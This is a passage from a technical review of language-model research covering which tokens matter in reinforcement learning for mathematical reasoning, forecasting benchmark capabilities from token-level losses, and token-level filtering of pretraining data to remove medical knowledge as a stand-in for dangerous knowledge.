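Lv and colleagues also tried to reconcile training on high-entropy tokens with seemingly conflicting advice to limit the influence of low-probability tokens. Other researchers had reported gains from doing so, warning that low-probability tokens produce such large updates that they can dominate training and make it unstable. The two recommendations seem to conflict because high-entropy positions tend to produce low-probability tokens.

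Their solution compares how surprising a token was with how surprising the model expected it to be. For a token with probability p at a position with entropy H, the relative surprisal index is

RSI = 1 + (ln p) / H.

The RSI is zero when the token is exactly as surprising as expected, close to 1 when it is very predictable, and strongly negative when the model picks an improbable token at a position where it was confident. A token with probability 0.01 has an RSI of −1.3 if the entropy is 2, but −45 if the entropy is 0.1. Lv and colleagues train only on tokens with an RSI between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8 to 0.95, so they would keep this token in the first case and drop it in the second.

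| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 12.2% | 18.5% | 29.1% |
| Top 20% by entropy | 11.6% | 17.9% | 29.9% |
| Reduced influence of low-probability tokens | 11.8% | 18.3% | 28.9% |
| Tokens in the RSI range | 14.3% | 21.8% | 31.2% |

In the 3-billion-parameter model, the gain disappeared when Lv and colleagues kept the very surprising tokens (18.5%), and mostly disappeared when they kept the very predictable ones (19.1%). This suggests that improbable choices do harm at confident positions, while equally improbable ones at uncertain positions may be useful. But they used a different upper limit for each model size, and with other limits the gain was sometimes below 0.1 points. They ran each setting once, so some of the advantage may come from picking the best of several limits.

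Researchers also disagree about whether the high-entropy tokens are forks. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compares the 1% of tokens with the lowest probability and the 1% with the highest entropy. "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" were common in the low-probability group, while the high-entropy group was mostly line breaks and mathematical terms such as "sqrt" and "times".

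The two studies summarized their tokens differently, which may explain much of this. Wang and colleagues ranked words by their average entropy. A line break is usually easy to predict, so it would rank low even if thousands of individual line breaks had high entropy. But Wang and colleagues' training rule selected individual positions, so it would have included those line breaks. The list of forking words therefore doesn't show what most of the selected 20% of tokens were.

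High entropy also doesn't mean the model is reasoning well. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) classifies about 25% of tokens as high-entropy and reports that the most uncertain ones were more common in failed solutions than in successful ones. Training on such tokens may help partly by discouraging choices that led to failure.

*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) keeps the low-entropy tokens for a different reason. It treats them as carriers of knowledge and trains on both low- and high-entropy tokens, with different constraints, to preserve what the base model can already do. By contrast, *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) supports the emphasis on uncertain tokens, at least late in training. After a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's rapid initial improvement slowed, learning was concentrated on a small group of tokens with high entropy and large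 updates.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Another way to find the important tokens is to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, took solutions written by trained models and measured how much the base model's prediction for each token differed from the trained model's. They studied two 32-billion-parameter models, one trained with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL. DAPO, which Wang and colleagues also used, allows larger changes than SimpleRL. The predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more positions.

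Meng and colleagues tested whether the few changed positions accounted for the improvement. They let one model write a solution but used the other model's token wherever the models' predictions differed by more than a set amount. The table gives the results on AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

| Main writer | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
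|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL model | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO model | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Swapping a small share of tokens was enough to add or remove the whole gain. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable in context, but the solutions still went wrong. This is strong evidence that the effects of reinforcement learning are concentrated in a few tokens, but it doesn't show that training needed only those tokens. Finding the places to swap required running the model already trained with reinforcement learning at every position.

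The changed positions also only partly match the high-entropy ones. Wang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning mainly alters the entropy of tokens that were already uncertain. Meng and colleagues found that most unchanged positions had low entropy, but that the DAPO model had also overturned some of the base model's confident predictions. Changes in the SimpleRL model fit Wang and colleagues' claim better. Selecting tokens by entropy would therefore miss some changes, and how many would depend on the training method.

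The changed tokens weren't distinctive words either. "The" was among the most frequent, even though most occurrences of it had hardly changed.

### Replacing single tokens

The most direct way to test whether a token matters is to replace it and let the model continue. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, tested every token in correct solutions to school mathematics problems this way. They substituted the model's second and third choices in turn and had the model rewrite the rest of the solution each time. If both new solutions gave a wrong answer, they labelled the original token critical. In one example, changing "calculate" to "determine" made no difference, but changing "consider" to "break" led to a wrong answer.

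Typically, fewer than 12% of tokens were critical. Ruan and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on only these tokens and compared the results with fine-tuning on all tokens and on an equal number of high-entropy tokens. The scores are averages over 11 mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | All tokens | High-entropy tokens | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3% | 50.1% | 55.1% |
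| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% | 60.7% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7% | 37.8% | 39.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 39.7% | 39.3% | 42.3% |

Selecting tokens by entropy helped the two Qwen2.5 models and slightly hurt the other three, so its value may depend on the model family. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates correct solutions and never learns from failed ones, so they don't directly contradict the reinforcement learning results. But they show that training on a small set of tokens can work better than training on all of them, even when the selected tokens aren't the most uncertain ones.

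The critical tokens also differ from forks. If a problem has three workable approaches, the token that selects one is a fork, but it isn't critical, because the other two also lead to the right answer. A digit in the middle of a calculation could be critical even if the model was almost certain of it.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, used a model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, to look for influential tokens. They describe a recurring pattern that begins with a planning token, which starts a new phrase and for which the model draws on tokens further back than usual. At the same point or soon afterwards comes an anchor token, such as a definition or an intermediate result, which the model draws on to produce many later tokens.

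They tested this on 70 mathematics problems by forcing the model to use a different likely token at a chosen position. When the position was influential, the rest of the solution shared fewer content words with the original (an overlap of 0.534, compared with 0.631 at positions with little influence). The lower overlap shows that the change redirected the text, but not whether the new answer was correct. Planning tokens had higher entropy than average, but the preceding words can almost completely determine an anchor token. An influential token can therefore have low entropy, and a rule that selects high-entropy tokens would skip it.

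In reinforcement learning, the same researchers kept all tokens but gave selected ones 50% more credit in successful solutions. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 39.4% with equal credit, 39.6% with extra credit for random tokens, 40.1% for high-entropy tokens and 43.2% for planning and anchor tokens. Extra credit for high-entropy tokens helped more on an arithmetic puzzle, where it raised accuracy from 52.6% to 57.7%, but choosing tokens at random produced about half of that gain, and choosing planning and anchor tokens raised accuracy to 63.1%. These results challenge the idea that entropy is the best guide to a token's importance, though giving some tokens extra credit is a milder change than ignoring the rest.

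A token's influence on a solution may also be a poor indicator of how useful it is in training. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, a 2025 analysis of exploration in reinforcement learning, reports that replacing high-entropy tokens affected accuracy when they were near the beginning of a solution but had little effect when they were near the end. Yet giving extra credit to later tokens produced better models than giving it to earlier ones.

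The replacement test in Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, looks like further support for the importance of hard tokens but is harder to interpret. They studied looped models, which pass each token through the same layers repeatedly before choosing it. They called a token hard if the model's confidence in it peaked during an earlier pass and then fell by more than a fixed amount. About 10% to 15% of tokens were hard by this definition, and these usually had high entropy as well. Yu and colleagues replaced up to five hard or five easy tokens in each correct solution:

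| Test | Correct answers lost after replacing easy tokens | After replacing hard tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 31.3% | 52.9% |
| StrategyQA (common-sense questions) | 25.9% | 71.9% |

However, the researchers left the rest of each solution unchanged when they replaced tokens. Changing a number mid-solution could not affect the final answer, because the model never recalculated anything. Accuracy could fall only if a replacement changed the final answer or the words that the scoring program used to find it. The table may therefore mostly show that hard tokens are more common in those places.

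In a second, more informative experiment in the same paper, Yu and colleagues subtracted part of the model's predictions in an earlier pass from its current predictions, then generated new solutions with it. Adjusting the predictions for every token raised accuracy on GSM8K from 33.2% to 36.4%. Adjusting only the hard tokens, 10.7% of the total, raised it to 35.7%, while adjusting only the easy ones raised it to 34.7%. The hard tokens included many numbers and arithmetic operators, the kind of token that Wang and colleagues had placed among the least uncertain.

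### Improving an ability that already exists

All of these models had already learned to write mathematics during pretraining. Reinforcement learning then mostly reordered the options they already ranked highly. Meng and colleagues found that, at the positions where predictions changed most, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of the DAPO model's first choices at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, although these rare cases might still be important.

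The uncertain positions also stayed largely the same. Wang and colleagues found that after 1,360 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the positions in the top 20% by entropy were also in the base model's top 20%. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made the base model's existing successes more frequent and added some new ones, but that every model tested lost more successes than it gained overall.

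Entropy is also a better guide to useful tokens in these solutions than it would be in pretraining data. When a model samples text from its own predictions, entropy and loss are equal on average. Its solutions to mathematics problems contain far fewer tokens whose uncertainty is unrelated to reasoning, so a rule that works on them might select mostly noise in web text.

The low-entropy tokens are easy at this stage because the model already learned spelling, grammar, notation and simple arithmetic in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can therefore largely exclude them, but a model that had never trained on such tokens could not write the solutions.

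## Forecasting capabilities from token-level losses

Before paying for a large training run, a developer wants to know what the finished model will be able to do. Scaling laws can predict its aggregate loss quite accurately from much smaller runs, but its benchmark scores are harder to predict. In 2025, Lourie, Hu and Cho found that only about 39% of the tasks in an earlier study improved predictably with scale. Models with nearly the same loss can also have quite different abilities.

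The measurement claim is that if a model's success at a task depends on predicting a few tokens correctly, measuring loss on those tokens might give better forecasts of that success, even if the model learned little from them.

### Equal losses, different abilities

Suppose a validation text has 1,000 tokens, and ten of them are the results of calculations that the text doesn't show. Two hypothetical models have the following losses, in nats.

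| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of 990 ordinary tokens | 2.000 | 1.978 |
| Loss on each of 10 results | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Average loss | 1.981 | 1.981 |
| Chance of getting one result right | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of getting three in a row right | 74% | 0.1% |

Model B makes up for its poor arithmetic by giving each ordinary token about 2% more probability than Model A does. It may have trained on more web pages and fewer textbooks. The average over the ten results shows the difference, but in real text nobody has marked those tokens in advance.

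*Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing et al., 2025) showed that the mix of training text can have this kind of effect. The study compared two series of models trained on the same sources in different proportions. At equal computation, they scored differently on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, and on the reasoning tasks in BBH. A forecast based only on computation would have been the same for both series.

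### Learning a weight for each token

Ge and colleagues then tried to learn which tokens matter for each benchmark. They replaced the average loss with a weighted one,

C = −(1/N) Σ w_i ln p(x_i | x_(<i)),

where p(x_i | x_(<i)) is the probability the model gave to token x_i, w_i is that token's weight, and N is the number of characters in the text. They call the full list of weights the capability salience vector. A sigmoid then converts C into a predicted accuracy:

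A = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(−α(C − β))).

Here γ is the accuracy of random guessing, β is the value of C at which accuracy is halfway between random guessing and 100%, and α sets how steeply accuracy changes. If the weights are positive, C is a loss, so α must be negative for accuracy to rise as C falls.

Neither the weights nor α and β are known at the start. Ge and colleagues found them by repeating three steps:

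1. A small language model reads the validation text, and a single added layer turns its internal state at each token into a weight.
2. With the weights fixed, choose the α and β that best fit the known benchmark scores of a set of models.
3. With α and β fixed, adjust the added layer to reduce the remaining error.

The text consisted of 550 examples, mostly from the benchmarks. Because the models used different tokenizers, the researchers spread each token's loss evenly over its characters and then regrouped the characters into a common set of tokens. They fitted the weights on smaller models and tested them on larger ones, such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2-72B. The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

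| Benchmark | Learned weights | Equal weights | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 0.00145 | 0.0240 | 0.0331 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 0.00226 | 0.0581 | 0.0827 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.00632 | 0.0746 | 0.0988 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.00449 | 0.00315 | 0.0333 |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 0.00371 | 0.0267 | 0.0357 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 0.00332 | 0.0269 | 0.0367 |

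Taking square roots gives a typical error in percentage points. On MMLU, this error fell from 15.5 points with equal weights to 3.8 with learned weights, and on GSM8K it fell from 27.3 to 7.9. Both sets of forecasts used the same text, so the improvement comes from the weights. On HellaSwag, equal weights did slightly better (5.6 points against 6.7), possibly because choosing a plausible continuation is close to what ordinary loss already measures.

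The loss on the correct answers alone gave the worst forecasts on every benchmark. Ge and colleagues attribute this to biases in each model's training data. Another possible reason is that accuracy also depends on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argued in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025).

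### The risk of overfitting

The 550 examples contain many thousands of tokens, but for each benchmark the procedure had only 38 models' scores to fit. If it could choose every token's weight freely, it could match those scores exactly in countless ways, most of them meaningless. Ge and colleagues reduced this risk by training only the one added layer, so tokens in similar contexts have to get similar weights. That layer still has far more parameters than there are models.

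A meaningless set of weights would probably have failed the test on ten larger models. However, each of the ten came from the same family as smaller models among the 38. The weights therefore carry over to larger models from known families, but may not to models from a new family.

The test models also had fairly similar scores. The four from the Yi-1.5 and Qwen2 families scored between 76% and 84% on MMLU, so an error of 3.8 points is about as large as the differences between them. Unlike equal weights, the method predicted roughly how well larger models would score, but this is weak evidence that it could predict which of two large models is better.

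Ge and colleagues also predicted the scores of their own two series of models during training, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, equivalent to a typical error of about one percentage point. This was an easier problem because the fitting data included early checkpoints from both series.

It is also unclear whether the forecasts depend on only a few tokens. In one solution to a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, the procedure gave the highest weights to tokens that a model can predict only by tracking the swaps. That fits the hypothesis, but Ge and colleagues did not report what share of the total weight such tokens had. Forecasts could improve just as much if the procedure gave moderately different weights to nearly all tokens.

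### Following an expert's solution

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave each model a problem and a complete expert solution, and recorded the model's predictions for every token of the solution. The experts were three stronger language models, and the researchers kept both their right and wrong solutions. A model that can't solve a problem by itself may still assign high probability to many of the expert's steps once it has read the steps before them.

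For each solution, they calculated weighted averages of the form

Φ = Σ w_t m_t / Σ w_t,

where m_t is some measure of the prediction at token t and w_t is its weight. They used ten measures:

- the loss
- the entropy of the prediction
- whether the expert's token is among the model's top 1, 2, 3 or 5 choices (four measures)
- the rank of the expert's token
- the reciprocal of that rank
- the gap in probability between the model's first choice and the expert's token
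- the probability of the model's first choice when that choice is wrong

One of the eight weightings treats all tokens equally. The other seven each favour one kind of token, namely those that are probable, improbable, common, rare, close to the average loss, at positions where the model is uncertain, or at positions where it is confident. Combining every measure with every weighting gives 80 scores, all computed from one pass over each solution.

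Patel and colleagues used these scores to rank 18 reasoning models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They evaluated the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly reversed. In each round, they chose or fitted a predictor on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two. The table gives the size of the correlation with the true ranking.

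| Predictor | Text | All six benchmarks | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | Web pages | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary loss | Expert solutions | – | 0.27 |
| Loss weighted by the expert's own probabilities | Expert solutions | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Best single score | Expert solutions | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Best three scores combined | Expert solutions | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| All 80 scores combined | Expert solutions | 0.81 | 0.88 |

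The rise from 0.36 to 0.81 is large, but several things changed at once: the text, the measure, the weighting and the use of known benchmark scores to fit the combination. The MMLU-Pro column, which helps separate these changes, shows that moving from web pages to expert solutions while keeping ordinary loss made the ranking worse, so relevant text wasn't enough. Style may have been one reason, because the 18 models had learned to reason from different sources, and a model whose solutions resemble the expert's will have a low loss on them whether or not it is better at the task.

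Much of the improvement came from combining scores. A single score reached an average correlation of 0.54, and a weighted sum of three reached 0.78. But the combination needs enough benchmarks with known results. When Patel and colleagues fitted it on one benchmark and tested it on the other five, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70. The test is a stricter check of generalization to new tasks than to new models, because each round used a random 60% of the models for fitting but the final correlation covered all 18.

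### Rare tokens or common ones

The procedure chose agreement with the expert on rare tokens more often than any other score. This score measures how often the model's first choice was the expert's token, with more weight on rare tokens. Patel and colleagues explain that almost every model predicts punctuation and common words well, so models differ mainly on things like variable names, technical terms and key quantities.

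This result doesn't show that rare tokens are important, because the weighting barely favors them. Each token's weight is 1 minus its frequency in the solutions. If commas make up 4% of all tokens, a comma has a weight of 0.96, while a word that makes up one token in a million has a weight of 0.999999. The score is therefore almost the same as unweighted agreement on all tokens, which was also among the scores chosen most often. The improvement probably came from replacing loss with agreement, since agreement doesn't depend on how much probability a model gives to a token it already ranks first. That would fit the finding that error-entropy, which depends only on ranks, had the cleanest trend across model families.

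The same researchers also used tiny models, with 4 to 90 million parameters, to predict which of 25 training corpora would produce the best model with 1 billion parameters. The best score for this favoured common tokens. It was how often the expert's token was among the tiny model's top five choices, weighted by the token's frequency, so that a comma counted 40,000 times as much as the one-in-a-million word. The score put more than 85% of pairs of corpora in the right order, using about 0.001% of the computation needed to train the larger model. Ranking the corpora equally well by the small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much computation.

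Patel and colleagues picked this score from the 80 because it did best, so the figure is somewhat optimistic. Still, a score that strongly emphasizes common tokens would be unlikely to do this well if only rare tokens carried useful information. Models this small probably can't predict the rare tokens in a solution whichever corpus they trained on, so the differences between corpora appear on the common ones.

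The combination of three scores also drew on more than one kind of token. Its most frequent components were the model's entropy at uncertain positions, which Patel and colleagues compare to the forking tokens of reinforcement learning, and the model's agreement with the expert on common tokens. They caution that these results show which scores were useful for ranking, but not why.

They also forecast accuracy within one training run of the open model OLMo 3 7B. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with scores from expert solutions, 5.9 with ordinary loss on web pages and 5.5 with the number of training steps. Ordinary loss was better on three of the ten benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, where its error was 0.1 points compared with 4.9.

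### Using every token's probability

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to make the forecasts instead of choosing tokens or formulas. The network, NeuNeu, has 19.5 million parameters and takes three inputs: the probabilities a language model currently gives to the correct tokens in 256,000 tokens of validation text, the model's benchmark accuracy at earlier checkpoints, and the amount of training between those checkpoints. NeuNeu predicts the model's accuracy at a later point in training, with a range of uncertainty.

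Hu and colleagues trained it on 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. They tested it on other runs, having it predict the rest of each run from the first 20%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. For comparison, they fitted a logistic curve for each task that converts average loss into accuracy, much like the sigmoid in the salience vector method. This baseline's error was 3.56 points, even though it used the true average loss at each later checkpoint rather than a forecast.

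However, NeuNeu also had the advantage of using the run's earlier scores, which the logistic curve did not receive. Hu and colleagues separated the two effects by training one version of the network without any losses and another with only average probabilities. The table shows average errors on five of the benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Logistic curve | Network, past scores only | Network, with averages | Network, with every token |
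|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Across all tasks, about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curve came from the past scores and the more flexible predictor. Token-level probabilities contributed the other 10%, or roughly 0.16 points. They cut the remaining error nearly in half on HellaSwag and PIQA but made almost no difference on MMLU. The salience vector did worse than plain loss only on HellaSwag. Since token-level probabilities helped on that benchmark here, the exception may have more to do with the particular models than with the task.

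Adding the average loss as an input made the forecasts worse on most benchmarks. This didn't remove any information, so the network must have learned a relationship between average loss and accuracy that held in its training runs but not in the new ones. This is a problem with using average loss across different kinds of runs, where the logistic curve also did worst. The curve's error was about four times as high on models from other families as on runs that differed from the training runs only in their random seed.

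NeuNeu's success gives little support to the idea that particular hard tokens reveal a model's abilities. The network receives a list of probabilities without the tokens, and during training the list was drawn from random positions in the text, so it is unlikely to have learned that a certain position is a step in a proof. It more likely uses the overall distribution of the probabilities, such as how many are close to 1.

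Hu and colleagues also found that their network worked better with probabilities than with losses as input. A fall in loss from 0.2 to 0.1 raises a token's probability by 0.086, while a fall from 7.0 to 6.9 raises it by only 0.0001. The version given probabilities therefore received almost no information about progress on the hardest tokens.

### When average loss is enough

The opposing view is that average loss is enough to forecast capabilities. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied what happens when developers run out of fresh text and have to repeat or paraphrase what they have. They trained several hundred models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens. Some models trained on each document once, some trained on it many times, and some also trained on up to 16 paraphrases of it, in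 styles such as a list of questions and answers.

When Qin and colleagues plotted task performance against validation loss, the runs from every strategy and model size fell on a single curve. This was true of average accuracy on five language tasks, and of the loss on reference answers for tasks too hard for such small models, including GSM8K and programming problems. It also held for each benchmark separately. They concluded that validation loss alone is enough to predict performance, regardless of how the model trained. The paraphrases didn't move the models off the curve, even though many were in question form and might have been expected to help with question answering in particular.

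The result is strong within the narrow conditions it covers. All the models had the same architecture, and all of their text came from one corpus. The paraphrases were new wordings of documents already in the training set. The models were too small to solve mathematics problems, so the study can't show that average loss predicts success at reasoning.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), which Patel and colleagues cite, also supports using average loss to predict capabilities. It reports a correlation of about −0.95 between loss per character and benchmark scores across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. Patel and colleagues found a much weaker 0.36, possibly because their 18 models had all learned to write long chains of thought after pretraining. This later training can greatly improve a model's mathematics without making it any better at predicting web pages.

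Architecture can also make token-level losses unreliable for forecasting capabilities. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied models in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts gives a model more parameters without increasing the computation per token. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens.

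Training and validation loss both kept falling as the number of experts increased. The loss on the correct answers in HellaSwag and in TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, also kept falling. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and a harder variant of it, the loss on the correct answers fell and then rose, and accuracy similarly improved and then declined. So beyond a certain point, models with lower average loss did worse on these mathematics tests. Among models with the same training loss, those that sent each token to more experts reasoned better.

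Nakamura and colleagues suggest that extra experts give a model more room to store facts but leave each expert less text to learn from, while reasoning needs both enough training per parameter and enough computation per token. The decline on GSM8K remained after reinforcement learning, and when they took each model's most frequent answer from 128 attempts. They found the same pattern in programming. Removing GSM8K problems and their imitations from the training text shifted the pattern somewhat after reinforcement learning, but not otherwise.

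These results are compatible. Let L be a model's average loss and ℓ its loss on the tokens that decide a task. Average loss is enough to forecast performance on the task if all the models being compared lie on the same curve, ℓ = f(L), because L then determines ℓ. Changing the model's size or repeating the same text seems to move models along this curve. Changing the architecture, the mixture of subjects or the later training can move them to a different curve, as with Models A and B.

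| What differs between the models | Does average loss predict the task? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size, amount of text, repetition, paraphrasing | Yes, in small models | Qin and colleagues |
| Number of experts | For recall, but not for mathematics or programming | Nakamura and colleagues |
| Proportions of the training text | Not reliably | Ge and colleagues |
| Family and later training | Poorly, for difficult reasoning | Patel and colleagues |

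A developer who scales up a fixed recipe can therefore rely largely on average loss, but one who compares recipes, or a new model with a competitor's, should measure something closer to the task.

### Anticipating sudden gains

Forecasts matter most for abilities that appear suddenly, including dangerous ones such as planning a cyberattack. A score can jump even when the loss on every token falls smoothly. For example, if a task requires a model to get 50 decisive tokens right in a row, each with loss ℓ, the model's chance of success is exp(−50ℓ).

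| Loss on each decisive token | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.0000002% |
| 0.20 | 0.005% |
| 0.10 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 8% |
| 0.025 | 29% |
| 0.0125 | 54% |

The loss halves at each step, but the score on a 100-problem test would probably be zero for the first two rows and perhaps the third, and would then seem to rise suddenly. The loss on those 50 tokens would have shown steady progress, while the average loss over a large corpus would barely have changed. All 50 tokens are also easy by the usual standard, with losses below 0.5 nats from the start, so monitoring only high-loss tokens would miss them.

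Token-level losses would give much less warning if the loss itself dropped suddenly, as the quantization model predicts for tokens that depend on a single skill. They should give more warning for tasks that draw on several skills.

None of the five studies tested dangerous abilities, so we can only infer that their methods would apply to such abilities. The approach of Patel and colleagues looks the most suitable because it needs only written solutions. A developer would not have to build a test laboratory or let a model attempt an attack, but somebody would have to write detailed solutions to dangerous problems and keep them secure. The method also ranks models without measuring how close any of them is to succeeding. A model could score well even if it couldn't start a solution on its own, because each step the expert has written makes the next more predictable.

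The other two methods depend on scores that may not exist yet. The salience vector needs models with different accuracies to fit its weights, so it can't be fitted for a task that every model so far has failed. NeuNeu can forecast tasks that were not in its training data, and its error on 13 such tasks was lower than that of logistic curves fitted to them directly. But it relies mostly on a run's earlier scores, which don't show how close the run is to success if they are all zero. Its 66 tasks were also all multiple-choice or similar, where even a weak model gets some answers right.

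Average loss could mislead a developer in either direction. The results on mixture-of-experts models show that a new model with the same loss as its predecessor could be considerably better at mathematics and programming if it uses more computation per token, so a developer who skipped new safety tests because the loss hadn't changed could miss the improvement. Conversely, a lower loss may come mostly from memorized facts, although some dangerous tasks depend mainly on those facts.

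## Filtering training data to remove dangerous knowledge

Knowledge of viruses or computer security can help people do harm. Training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests leaves that knowledge in its parameters, so a developer can instead filter out the relevant text before pretraining. Developers usually choose training data to make a model more capable, and a quality filter can stop helping with that once they have enough computation. This filter is meant to make the model worse at something.

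If a model learns most of a capability from a few tokens, filtering could be precise, because a developer could delete those tokens and keep nearly everything else. It could also be fragile, since the model might still learn the capability from a few missed tokens.

### How much a filter can miss

Suppose a corpus of a trillion tokens includes a billion tokens on a dangerous subject. A filter with 95% recall removes 950 million of them and misses 50 million, which is as much text as 500 long novels. If the filter also wrongly flags 1% of everything else, it deletes about 10 billion harmless tokens, more than ten for every dangerous one it removes.

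How much the tokens the filter misses matter depends on how quickly a model learns from them. For example, suppose the reducible part of the model's loss on the subject is proportional to D^(−0.3), where D is the number of tokens about the subject that remain in the training text. The exponent is invented, but scaling laws have this general form.

| Recall | Tokens left | Reducible loss, relative to no filter |
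|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 billion | 1.0 |
| 95% | 50 million | 2.5 |
| 99.5% | 5 million | 4.9 |
| 99.95% | 500,000 | 9.8 |

Raising the filter's recall from 95% to 99.5% cuts the leftover text tenfold, which doubles the loss. The last few percent of recall therefore account for a large part of the filter's effect. This calculation leaves out anything the model learns about the subject from other text.

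Recall can also be misleading if a model learns much more from some tokens than from others. Suppose it learns most of what it knows about the subject from 10 million of the billion tokens, but these look less typical of the subject, so the filter finds only half of them. The filter's overall recall could still be 95%, even though 5 million of those tokens remain in the corpus.

### Removing medicine token by token

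In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filters that work on individual tokens. They could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and the study of viruses, but not public health or psychiatry.

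They needed examples of text with every token marked as medical or not. To produce these, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal state at each token into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. The procedure had three steps:

1. Have one language model describe each feature of the open model Gemma 2 9B and another pick out the medical ones. After the removal of features with unreliable descriptions, this left 600.
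2. Label a token medical if at least two of these features are far more active than usual (four standard deviations above their average).
3. Label a neighbouring token medical too if at least one medical feature is active there, and repeat until no more tokens qualify.

The third step extends the labels from single words to whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter". Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs less. It combines two small language models, one reading the text forwards and the other backwards, because the words that show whether "virus" means a disease or a computer program may come after it. The classifier agreed with the labels on 89% of tokens.

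They then filtered educational web text in two ways. Loss masking keeps medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model can't use it as context either. For comparison, they trained a third set of models on text from which a classifier had removed whole documents.

Medical tokens were widely scattered, and only about 23% of documents had none. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still misses medical passages elsewhere. Models can learn from such passages. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which picked up some French from short quotations in English web pages.

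### Results for medicine and biology

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To measure the effect of a filter, they asked how much less computation a model would have needed to reach the same medical loss with unfiltered text:

slowdown = computation used with the filter / computation needed without it.

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Training computation for these models grows roughly with the square of their size. This implies that, after document filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. After token removal, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. The smallest model in the series is larger than that, so the 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extrapolating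 the curve for unfiltered models.

A huge difference in computation can also correspond to a fairly modest difference in loss. For example, if loss is proportional to computation to the power −0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown means the loss is 1.6 times as high.

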